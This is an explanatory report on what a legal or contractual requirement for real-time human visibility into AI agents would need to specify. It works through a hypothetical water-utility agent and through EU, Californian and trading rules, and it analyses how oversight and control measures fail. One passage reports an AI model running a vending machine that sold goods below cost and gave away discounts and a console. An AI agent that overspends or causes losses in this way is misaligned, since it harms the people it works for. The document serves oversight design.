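# Real-time human visibility into automated decisions: what a legal or technical requirement would need to specify

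## What a visibility clause would be

A visibility clause is a requirement in a law, technical standard or contract that named people be able to see what an automated system is doing, and why, while they can still change the outcome. These systems range from software that assesses claims for social benefits to AI agents, which are systems built on AI models that use software tools to carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Most organisations that run such systems keep records and can work out afterwards what went wrong. That may be enough for a mistaken payment, which a bank can sometimes reverse, but not for a wrong drug dose or a valve opened by mistake.

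"Visibility clause" is only a working label for this requirement and has no settled legal meaning. Existing contract clauses of that name concern something else. The samples in Law Insider's *Common use of Visibility Clause in Contracts* come from grant agreements and require the recipient to name the Belgian State as donor. The European Commission similarly tells recipients of EU money to acknowledge its source in *Communicating and raising EU visibility*. A drafter who uses only the heading "Visibility" in a public contract may therefore get a publicity requirement, such as displaying a logo on a website. Provisions closer to the requirement discussed here have other names. They include Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk systems, and California's SB 833, a bill on human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure.

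In a hypothetical example, a water utility runs an AI agent that adjusts pumps, valves and chemical dosing across its network. The agent takes 600 actions an hour, or one every six seconds. Most are easy to undo, since a pump that has sped up can slow down again. Twelve of the 600, such as releasing a tank of treated water into a river, are hard to reverse. The agent announces each of those twelve on a screen watched by one operator, who then has 90 seconds to stop the action.

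Those 90 seconds are the intervention window, the time between an action becoming visible and becoming hard to reverse. The operator is the overseer, the person assigned to watch the system in use and step in. The utility is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and the company that supplied the agent is the provider. Anyone in a household whose taps run dry is an affected person, someone the system's decision is about or takes effect on.

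### The questions a drafter must answer

The requirement "The operator shall have real-time visibility of the system" leaves almost everything unspecified. The utility could comply by putting a screen of scrolling text in a room that nobody enters. A usable clause has to answer seven questions.

1. Which systems does it cover? *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) separates AI that steers something continuously, such as a self-driving car, from AI that decides case by case, such as software that handles insurance claims. Some systems straddle the line. Predictive maintenance software monitors machinery without a break, yet each warning it produces is a separate case for the plant operator. The water agent straddles it too, and a duty to show "each decision" would mean little for the part of its work that is constant small adjustment.
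2. Who sees? The operator, the utility's engineers, a regulator and a household have different uses for a view of the agent. People outside the organisation may not even know to ask for one: as EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, points out, individuals are not always aware that an automated system is making decisions about them.
3. What do they see? *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what the user of an agent needs to know: what it is doing now, why, which tools it used and with what inputs, where to step in, and whether an action can be undone. Some products go further and let the user edit the agent's plan before anything runs, a design that *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) files under "visible thoughts, plans, and actions".
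4. How soon? A complete and accurate daily report on the utility's twelve hourly actions would arrive hours too late. Even a screen that refreshed every two minutes could swallow a whole 90-second window.
5. How truthfully? The operator sees pixels, not pumps. Something has to tie the display to what the agent did, and someone other than the display's designer has to be able to check the tie.
6. With what power to act? The clause should name the stop, the delay or the change that the overseer can make, and give the overseer authority to make it without first phoning a manager.
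7. How does anyone prove compliance? A photograph of the control room proves that a screen exists. It is no evidence that the operator would catch a bad release.

The answers depend on one another. More detail takes longer to read, so the answer about content partly determines the answer about speed.

### Visibility, explanation, logging, oversight and control

Visibility, explanation, log, oversight and control mean different things, though drafters often use them interchangeably. Visibility means being able to see what a system is doing while it does it, as a driver sees the car's speed on the dashboard. An explanation is an account of why a system produced a given output, such as a mechanic's account of why a car braked on an empty road. A log is a stored, time-stamped record of what a system received, did and changed, like the one investigators read from a car's data recorder after a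 crash. Oversight is watching a system and judging whether something needs correcting, as a driving instructor does beside a learner. Control is whatever changes or limits the system's behaviour, such as the instructor's second brake pedal or a limiter that caps a van's speed with nobody watching.

Any of these can exist without the others. The utility might keep a perfect log that nobody reads until Monday. It might give the operator an excellent display but no stop button, so she has visibility without control and can see the tank emptying but can't stop it.

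The boundary between oversight and control causes the most trouble in legal texts. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reviews how management scholars and AI researchers use the two words, finds the usage inconsistent, and tries to settle the boundary. It defines control as operational measures that act before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight either looks back at what has happened or works at the level of policy and governance, and its purpose is detection, repair and incentives to do better. A hard cap on the agent's chlorine dosing would be control, and a monthly review of its releases would be oversight.

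The definition is useful, but it becomes unclear where a visibility clause would apply. Manheim and Homewood also recognise "active oversight", in which a person monitors a system in real time and steps in, and they accept that oversight meant to prevent harm needs a control to do so. Their example is a human inspector at the end of an automated production line. Management can describe the same arrangement either as an inspector overseeing the line or as a single system that includes the inspector. A drafter should therefore not rely on the word "oversight" to create a duty to intervene, and should write the stop button into the text.

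On their account, active oversight works only if the person understands the system and can intervene before the harm occurs. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to intervene, however quickly the information is displayed. When a language model writes code into a large, complex program, a reviewer can watch every change as it appears and still not know what it will do, because often the program's own developers don't know either.

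Manheim and Homewood therefore argue that whoever claims a system is under supervision should justify the claim. That organisation should write down which risk the supervision addresses, what has to be true for it to work, how it can fail and when someone will review it. They also offer a rough measure, coverage times detection times remediation, for cases where nothing better exists. Suppose every one of the utility's hard-to-reverse actions reaches the screen, the operator recognises half of the bad ones, and she stops half of those in time. Coverage is 1, detection 0.5 and remediation 0.5, so the arrangement prevents a quarter of the harm. The inputs would be hard to estimate honestly, but the measure shows that even perfect visibility prevents little harm if the operator can't recognise a bad action or can't stop it.

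### Seeing and being told

The existing legal term for seeing into an institution is transparency. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) argues that the word has drifted from letting people see to telling them something. Under disclosure, an outsider gets the minutes, the dataset or the source code and draws her own conclusions, whereas under communication, the organisation decides what to tell her about the information it holds. The drift predates AI. When the European Central Bank came under pressure to open up, it argued that transparency meant structuring information so that the public could understand it, which left the bank in charge of the structuring.

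With AI the drift takes a technical form, because many tools for explaining an opaque model build a second, simpler model that approximates the original, often from different input features. The provider usually builds this second model and has a stake in how the result looks, while the original stays closed. Busuioc and colleagues discuss this alongside the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a tax authority's algorithm disproportionately flagged citizens with a migration background. Officials told people who challenged the system that they could not access its inputs, and reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so".

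There is an obvious reply, and the article takes it up: a neural network may have billions of internal weights, and publishing them shows a layperson nothing. Busuioc and colleagues answer that journalists, regulators and researchers can read such material on the public's behalf. That is a good answer for a court or a newspaper, which has months. It is a poor one for an operator with 90 seconds, who needs information that somebody has already digested. So a visibility clause can't simply side with disclosure against communication. It needs a readable display for the overseer and, behind it, the raw record, open to someone who did not design the display. (The article analyses the draft AI Act, so its complaints about particular provisions may not fit the adopted text. The worry about who writes the account doesn't depend on the draft.)

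### The layers of oversight

An overseer does not work alone, and a clause that treats her as the only safeguard will require too much of her. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe the people around her in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity, meaning that an organisation has to assign it to someone and train them, and they judge it by whether harm becomes rarer or less severe.

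Their framework has a task layer and an oversight layer. The task layer contains the job itself, the AI system, the people who do the job with it and the rules they work under. The oversight layer contains the people who monitor all of this, along with their own tools and rules. In their hospital example, the task layer includes an AI tool that flags suspected bleeding on head scans and the emergency clinicians who act on its flags. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses. One person can have a role in both layers. For example, a radiologist who corrects the tool's report while treating a patient is both using the tool and overseeing it.

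The oversight layer then divides by what the watcher can change. Real-time oversight halts or corrects a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist fixes the report on one patient. Systemic oversight looks across many cases and changes the system: a designer notices that the model's performance is drifting and retrains it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, and here the example is a hospital compliance officer who uses patient reports to order retraining. (The definition of compliance oversight also includes the words "in real-time", though an officer working from patient reports presumably moves a good deal more slowly.)

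At the utility, the operator with her 90 seconds is the real-time layer, and a visibility clause is mostly about her. Suppose the agent tries to empty the same tank every time a particular sensor fails. She can stop it six times in a shift, but she can't repair the agent. Gaube and colleagues allow for this by letting an overseer pass a flag from one layer to another. A clause that gave the operator a display but no way to reach the engineers would waste much of what she learns.

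They also set out what monitoring and intervention each require. To monitor, people must have the right information, notice the relevant part of it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the intervention must be feasible at that moment. A rule about displays supplies the information and can help people notice what is relevant, but it does much less to help them interpret it or intervene. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without any real means of doing so.

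The framework came out of a research seminar. Its developers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics by filling in a template for each. In the hiring case, this exposed a risk that neither of two designated overseers would take responsibility. The template can therefore reveal gaps in planned oversight, but the trials did not measure whether using it helps overseers catch more errors. The developers also concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many AI agents interact.

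### In the loop and on the loop

Two stock phrases describe the real-time overseer's role. A person "in the loop" approves each action before it happens. datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open data portal, gives the example of a social benefits application, in which the AI extracts data from the documents, checks it against other systems and drafts a decision before an employee decides and signs. A person "on the loop" watches a system that acts by itself, and can interrupt it.

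In practice, the two differ in what happens when the person does nothing. The benefits application waits until the employee acts, but the tank empties 90 seconds after the announcement unless the water operator stops it, so she is on the loop. The utility could put her in the loop by adding a hold, which makes an action wait until a person releases it.

Holding all 600 actions would leave her six seconds for each, and she would soon be clicking without reading. Manheim and Homewood write that a person whose job is to approve what the machine has already determined adds only a veneer of oversight. Holding just the twelve means one approval every five minutes on average, which looks manageable, although waiting could do harm if a main has burst and the release is urgent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), which calls for real-time intervention wherever an agent's actions are irreversible, proposes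 a way to limit that harm. The software would suspend only the steps that depend on the held action's output and continue with the others, then re-check the suspended steps against current readings before running them. Pumps on the far side of the network, for example, would keep adjusting while the release awaited approval.

The labels are too loose to put into a contract. Manheim and Homewood at one point use "on the loop" for fixing failures that someone has already identified, which is different from interrupting an action under way. A drafter does better to specify which actions wait, who can release them, and what the agent does if nobody answers within the 90 seconds.

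## What AI and data protection law already requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is probably the closest existing text to a general visibility clause. It requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system while it runs. The Act also covers logs (Article 12), the provider's instructions (Article 13), the deployer's duties (Article 26) and explanations to affected persons (Article 86). The EU's data protection law, its directive on platform work and a set of Californian regulations give further rights to people subject to automated decisions. Under nearly all of these rules, someone receives information before or after the system acts.

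"High-risk" is a legal category. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts, which can also make the AI inside a product high-risk. AI used in water supply is high-risk only if it is a "safety component", according to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes that condition as part of a narrow gateway to the high-risk category.

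The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Under its recitals, a system intended solely to optimise performance or improve efficiency has no safety function. A provider that sold the water agent only as a way to cut pumping costs could therefore argue that Article 14 does not apply. If the agent's chemical dosing makes it a safety component, however, the high-risk rules would cover it.

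### Logs and instructions

Article 12 (*Record-keeping*) requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risky situations and substantial changes to the system, and must support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. For monitoring, the same events could also feed a live view on the operator's screen. But Article 12 sets no deadline for writing entries and does not require anyone to read them.

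It also leaves largely open what the log must contain. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The water agent's provider has to work out for itself which events are "relevant".

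A typical log records inputs, outputs, timestamps, software tools used and errors. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that this is not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles or from oversight that nobody properly exercised. The utility's log might show that the agent announced a tank release and that the release went ahead 90 seconds later, but not whether the operator read the announcement, misunderstood it, or believed a colleague was dealing with it.

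Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer, before it uses the system, instructions that describe the system's purpose, tested accuracy, foreseeable risks and oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read its logs. The utility might learn from them, for instance, that the agent becomes unreliable when a flow sensor floods. The instructions must cover the system's technical ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so they may contain little about why the agent chooses one action over another. They also don't show the operator what the agent is doing at any given moment.

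### What Article 14 lets the overseer do

Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". Its fourth paragraph lists five abilities the system must give the overseer. At the utility, these would mean roughly the following.

- (a) The overseer can understand what the system can and can't do, and can monitor its operation well enough to detect and deal with anomalies. The operator needs to know that a flooded sensor confuses the agent, and she needs some way to notice that it has happened.
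- (b) She can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A warning in her training might satisfy this on paper, whether or not it changes what she does.
- (c) She can interpret the output correctly, with the interpretation tools available. If the screen shows "release T4", she has to know which tank that is, where the water will go and roughly how much of it there is.
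- (d) She can decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output. She can slow a pump that the agent has sped up. Reversal is no help once treated water has reached the river.
- (e) She can intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. An agent that freezes with the release valve open has halted, though hardly in a safe state.

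Points (a) and (e) together come close to requiring visibility, because a person needs some current view of events to monitor the system and interrupt it. But Article 14 sets no maximum delay between an action and its appearance on the screen. A display that refreshed every two minutes, too slowly for the operator, would still run "during the period" of use. The article also does not list what the display must contain or prescribe a test of whether the overseer can catch a bad action. Technical standards may eventually fill some of these gaps.

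The words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify all five abilities. A provider could invoke them to justify a sparse display, or a stop button that halts the whole agent but can't stop a single release. The utility could respond by citing the third paragraph, which requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the risks, the level of autonomy and the context of use. An agent that can empty a tank 90 seconds after announcing its intention is both high-risk and highly autonomous, so a slow display would be hard to defend as proportionate. The result would still depend on how a court or regulator weighed those factors, and their decision would come too late to help the operator during her shift.

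Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, trace this flexibility back through the policy papers that preceded the Act. The Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI was more explicit about timing than the final Article 14, which does not contain the phrase "real time". The White Paper's possible forms of oversight included monitoring a system in operation, with the ability to correct it in real time or disable it, and having a person review an output before it takes effect.

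An expert group whose guidelines the Commission adopted suggested that intensive testing could compensate for weaker human supervision. A provider that has tested heavily could therefore argue for a display that shows less. Griesel and Matschak see limits to this flexibility because the systems concerned are already high-risk. However, they completed their analysis in April 2024, based on the provisional text.

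Article 14 contains one firm rule about waiting. A deployer may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This is a hold in the sense used earlier. The requirement does not apply to police, migration, border and asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The drafters could have written a similar rule for physical actions that are hard to reverse, but they left those to the general wording.

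### What the deployer must do

Under Article 14, providers can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. If the water agent's provider only specified measures, the utility might have to build the operator's screen itself.

Article 26 then requires the utility to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The utility must monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". If those instructions don't specify how current the display has to be, Article 26 doesn't set a figure either. The utility also remains free to organise its own staff and resources, so it could give one operator three other screens to watch.

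The article sets time limits for reporting, record-keeping and permission, but none for how soon the operator must see an agent's action. If the utility has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. It must report a serious incident immediately and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Police who use facial recognition on recorded footage in a targeted search may have up to 48 hours to request authorisation.

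Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must also tell those people that the system is being used on them. The article does not specify when they must give this second notice. An applicant could be told that AI is sorting applications without being told what it did with hers.

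Of the things Article 26 requires, authority is the one a utility could most easily provide on paper but not in practice. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor's paper on human oversight, describes operators who don't override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. It also cites the UK exam regulator's 2020 grading algorithm, which gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

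In its paper, the EDPS also warns against assuming that a system will hand control to a person when it meets a case it can't handle. A system may register high uncertainty and carry on unless its designers built in a way to escalate, so the operator can't safely take the absence of an alert as evidence that nothing is wrong. The EDPS expressly avoids interpreting the law, so its paper is not an authority on what Article 14 means. But it warns that rules built on simple assumptions about oversight can leave obligations unclear or short of detail, and Article 14 seems open to that criticism.

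### Explanations to affected persons

Article 86 gives people a right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of an Annex III system, has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and, in that person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation comes after the decision, and the article sets no deadline for it.

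BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. That standard would help someone who had lost a loan. But Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure, so a household whose taps had run dry would have no right under it to learn why, even if the agent had emptied the wrong tank.

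### When the Act applies, and the fines

Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, including the water agent, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered through the product laws in Annex I. The reasons given in its recitals include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the consolidated text, shows that the high-risk rules will apply to most systems already in service only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A private utility that installed the agent in 2026 and never significantly changed its design could run it indefinitely without being subject to Article 14. Replacing the underlying AI model might count as a significant change, though this could be disputed.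 Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

Article 86 has, on a literal reading, applied since 2 August 2026, because the postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the right it grants concerns high-risk systems, and the provision that makes Annex III systems high-risk is among those postponed. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* dates the Annex III rules to December 2027 and does not mention Article 86 separately. Anyone who relied on the right before then would face a strong objection that no system yet counts as high-risk.

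Once the duties apply, a provider or deployer that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, under Article 99 of the Act (reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*). For smaller firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, and the Omnibus extended that concession to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business category. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine would be €15 million under the ordinary rule and €3 million under the concession. This fine does not cover breaches of Article 86, so penalties for those depend on national rules.

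### How Article 14 fits AI agents

Article 14 refers repeatedly to a system's "output", which the overseer interprets, disregards or overrides. This wording suits a program that recommends rejecting a loan better than it suits the water agent, where the harm may come from a sequence of actions.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an office vending machine run by Anthropic's AI model Claude. Claude found drinks that employees wanted and adjusted the stock. Over the month it also repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and the business lost money. A later version, running a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. A supervisor who approved each discount separately might have found most of them reasonable, but a running total would have made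 the loss obvious.

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's oversight rules are poorly suited to systems designed to work largely without people. The Act assumes that a system has clear limits when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that provider and deployer have distinct roles. An agent that chooses its own tools and adapts as it works fits none of these assumptions well. Many agents also fall outside the high-risk category, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them.

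*AI Agents Under EU Law* finds that the Act's definition of an AI system already covers agents, so providers aren't exempt merely because the Act doesn't define "agent". As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had not published guidance specifically on agents. The Omnibus has since added "Agentic AI" to an annex, but only in a list of codes describing what certification bodies may assess, which doesn't help an overseer.

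The paper recommends that a provider first list everything the agent can do to the outside world, the data and systems it connects to, and the people it affects. At the utility, someone making this list would identify tank releases as hard to reverse and throttle changes on a pump as harmless. Without the list, nobody could say which actions deserve the operator's attention. *AI Agents Under EU Law* also concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace, even if it has a good screen.

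The same paper calls for live intervention wherever an agent's actions are irreversible, and the wording of Article 14 offers a fairly good argument for this. Point (d) gives the overseer the ability to override or reverse an output, and point (e) the ability to interrupt the system. For an irreversible action, such as emptying a tank, these abilities are useful only if the overseer has them before the action takes effect. The EDPS reaches a similar view on practical grounds. It regards real-time supervision as potentially the most consequential kind because a person can still step in before the output takes effect.

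The case for intervention is strong for the utility's twelve hard-to-reverse actions an hour and weak for the other 588. A provider could object that Article 14 requires a means of stopping the system and does not refer to individual actions, that heavy testing makes a live check disproportionate, and that delaying urgent releases creates its own risks. The last objection has some merit. A contract can settle the matter by naming the twelve actions, which is safer than waiting for a court to find the duty in the word "proportionate".

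### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies when the system processes information about identifiable people. It normally doesn't cover pump pressures, but if the utility let the agent use payment records to cut off one household's supply, the GDPR would apply to that decision.

Under Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, an organisation that makes solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects must tell people that it does so. It must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences. This information is due at the time of collection if the data comes from the person (Article 13), and generally within a month if it comes from elsewhere (Article 14). At that stage the organisation hasn't yet decided anything about the person, so it can describe only its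 general method.

Article 15 lets a person ask for the same kind of information later. The organisation normally has a month to answer and can take two more for complex or numerous requests. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how specific the answer must be. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result.

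The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every computational step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed material to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

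For a visibility clause, the judgment is most useful as a test of what information to show. An operator, like a credit applicant, is better off being told "the agent would not release this tank if sensor 7 read below 80%" than being given a page of model weights. The judgment doesn't help with timing, because the customer sought her explanation after the refusal.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. The article does not require the human to intervene before the decision takes effect. Fines for breaching these rights can reach €20 million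 or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This exceeds the maximum fine for breaching the AI Act's oversight duties.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might have an employee approve the system's decisions and claim that the article no longer applies, even if the employee accepts every recommendation. The Court of Justice limited one version of this argument in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, which held that a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

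The EDPS's example of the practical problem is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the rating. The paper recommends that when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer treat the system as if it were deciding alone and supervise it accordingly.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the right in Article 22 of the GDPR not to be subject to certain automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. The proposal would also let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, does not contain these changes. It amends the AI Act and the EU's regulations on aviation safety and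 machinery, not the GDPR. The Article 22 proposal must be adopted separately, so a drafter should check its status before copying the present wording into a long contract.

### Platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people such as couriers and drivers who get their work through an app. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to turn it into national law. A directive binds states, so until a state passes that law, a courier there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private platform.

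Article 9 requires platforms to tell workers which automated systems monitor or make decisions about them. The information includes the kinds of data used and the main parameters behind decisions. Platforms must provide it by the first working day, before changes that affect working conditions, and whenever the worker asks. Workers' representatives receive a fuller version.

Article 10 of the directive requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how these systems' decisions affect workers. Platforms must also have enough competent people to oversee the systems, with authority to override automated decisions. The directive protects these overseers from dismissal or discipline for doing so. The AI Act has no equivalent protection, though the fear of consequences, which the EDPS describes, is a common reason for not intervening.

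Article 10 of the directive also imposes a true hold by requiring a human being to take any decision to suspend or terminate a worker's account. Software can recommend either step but can't carry it out alone. Under Article 11, the platform must give the worker a written statement of reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply.

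These rules divide decisions by severity, much as the utility might separate its twelve hard-to-reverse actions from the rest. An app can offer a courier her next delivery without a person's approval, but a person must decide whether to end her work on the platform. How the platform arranges the reviewer's work determines whether that person has enough information and time to disagree with the software.

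### California

The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to meet the duties described here. The rules apply to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds when they use the technology for significant decisions about finance, housing, education, employment or healthcare. They would not cover the water agent's control of valves, which is closer to the subject of California's SB 833.

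Before a business uses the technology on people, it must notify them of the technology's purpose and how it works. People can usually opt out, although in some cases the business may instead offer an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. If someone opts out after processing has begun, the business has up to 15 business days to stop. People can also ask afterwards how the technology's logic and output contributed to a decision about them. The business has 45 days to respond and can extend that by another 45.

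The most reusable part of the Californian rules is their definition of human involvement. The rules apply where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. An employee who clicks "approve" without opening the file doesn't meet these conditions, so the rules still apply to the business. A drafter could adapt the three conditions for the person who releases a held action at the utility, but would need to add a time limit, because a reviewer could meet all three long after a tank has emptied.

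### The obligations compared

| Obligation | Who sees | Before, during or after | What was done, or why | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12: logs | Provider and deployer | After, unless the log also feeds a live display | What was done | None |
| AI Act, Article 13: instructions for use | Deployer | Before | How the system works in general; reasons only "where applicable" | None |
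| AI Act, Article 14: human oversight | Overseer | During, with no maximum delay | What is being done, with help in interpreting it | Override, reverse or interrupt, "as appropriate and proportionate" |
| AI Act, Article 26: monitoring | Deployer and its overseers | During | What is being done, as far as the instructions provide | Deployer must suspend use if it has reason to suspect a risk |
| AI Act, Article 26: notices | Workers and affected persons | Before, for workers; no time set for others | Only that the system is in use | None |
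| AI Act, Article 86: explanation | Affected person, except in critical infrastructure | After, with no deadline | Why | None |
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14: information | Affected person | When data is collected, or generally within a month if it comes from elsewhere | General logic and likely consequences | None |
| GDPR, Article 15: access | Affected person | On request, normally within a month | Why, including the procedure actually applied | None |
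| GDPR, Article 22: automated decisions | Human reviewer, if the person asks for one | Usually after | Not specified | Person can refuse solely automated decisions, with exceptions, and can contest permitted ones |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 9: information | Workers, their representatives and, on request, authorities | Before, and on request | What the systems monitor and decide, and the main parameters | None |
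| Platform Work Directive, Article 10: human oversight | Platform's overseers | Before a suspension or termination; evaluation at least every two years | Effects of decisions on workers | Overseers can override; a person must decide suspensions and terminations |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11: reasons and review | Worker | Written reasons by the day a serious decision takes effect | Why | Worker can request a review, with a reply within two weeks |
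| California: notice and opt-out | Affected person | Before | Purpose and general method | Opt-out, with exceptions |
| California: access | Affected person | After, normally within 45 days of a request | Why | None |

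## Sector rules that already require a live view

Article 14 of the AI Act sets no deadline for showing an action to an overseer, but rules in some other fields are more exact. EU rules on algorithmic trading require an alert within five seconds, and US aircraft rules list the kinds of change in an autopilot's behaviour that pilots must be able to see. Rules on automated driving, weapons and clinical software also deal with what a person can see, although the clinical rule is a condition for exempting software from regulation rather than a direct duty. Official investigations into a trading loss, two airliner crashes and a pedestrian's death help in judging these rules, because investigators worked out what the people on duty could see and when.

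### Algorithmic trading

A trading algorithm can send thousands of orders to an exchange before anyone reads the first one. Article 16 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) therefore requires an investment firm to "monitor in real time all algorithmic trading activity" under its trading code, including its clients', whenever it is sending orders. Staff look for signs of disorderly trading, and their software must generate alerts "within five seconds after the relevant event".

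The five seconds start at the event itself, so any delay in detecting it counts against the firm. If the water agent's announcement took the full five seconds to reach the screen, the operator would still have 85 of her 90 seconds. The drafters explained the figure in a recital to the parallel rule for trading venues, published on EUR-Lex, writing that alerts should come as close to instantly as technology allows. That reasoning is based on what software can do and doesn't address how much time a person needs.

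The rules set no corresponding numerical time limit for the response. Staff must act "in a timely manner", and the firm must have a process for remedial action as soon as possible after an alert, including an orderly withdrawal from the market if necessary. A recital allows for "a reasonable level of efficiency and expenditure", which a firm could cite to defend a slow response.

Article 16 is stricter about who monitors the algorithm. Both the trader in charge of it and a risk control function must do so, and the risk control function must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge her. The second monitor can be an outside contractor. Regulators and trading venues must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times, and the firm must periodically test its contact channels, including those for use outside trading hours. The water utility has one operator, and no one has yet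 checked whether the duty engineer answers the phone at night.

Article 12 of the same regulation, as the European Commission adopted it, requires a firm to be able to cancel immediately "any or all" of its unexecuted orders, which the regulation calls kill functionality. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, because it can't cancel one algorithm's orders without knowing which they are. The water operator likewise needs to be able to stop either a single action or the whole agent, since she may hesitate to shut down the agent over one doubtful release.

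Firms must also test the arrangement under load. Each year they check that their controls, including the live monitoring, can withstand twice the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months. If 600 actions an hour were the water agent's busiest rate, an equivalent test would run it at 1,200 and check whether announcements still reached the screen on time. (The regulation tests the systems and procedures in this way. It has no equivalent figure for the number of alerts one person can handle.)

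ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) adds non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator. It followed a review of firms' controls, prompted by a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets, that found practices often diverged and were "not always robust". Under the guidance, a hard block stops any order beyond a set limit, and a trader can't override it alone. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader before the order goes out. ESMA recommends that dismissing the warning should require a deliberate step, such as re-entering the order details, and that repeated soft blocks should alert monitoring staff.

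The briefing also covers large orders that software splits into many small ones. Each small order might pass its own limit while the total far exceeds what anyone intended, so ESMA expects firms to check the running total as well. The utility has a similar problem with pumps and valves, because fifty adjustments that are harmless individually could together drain a district.

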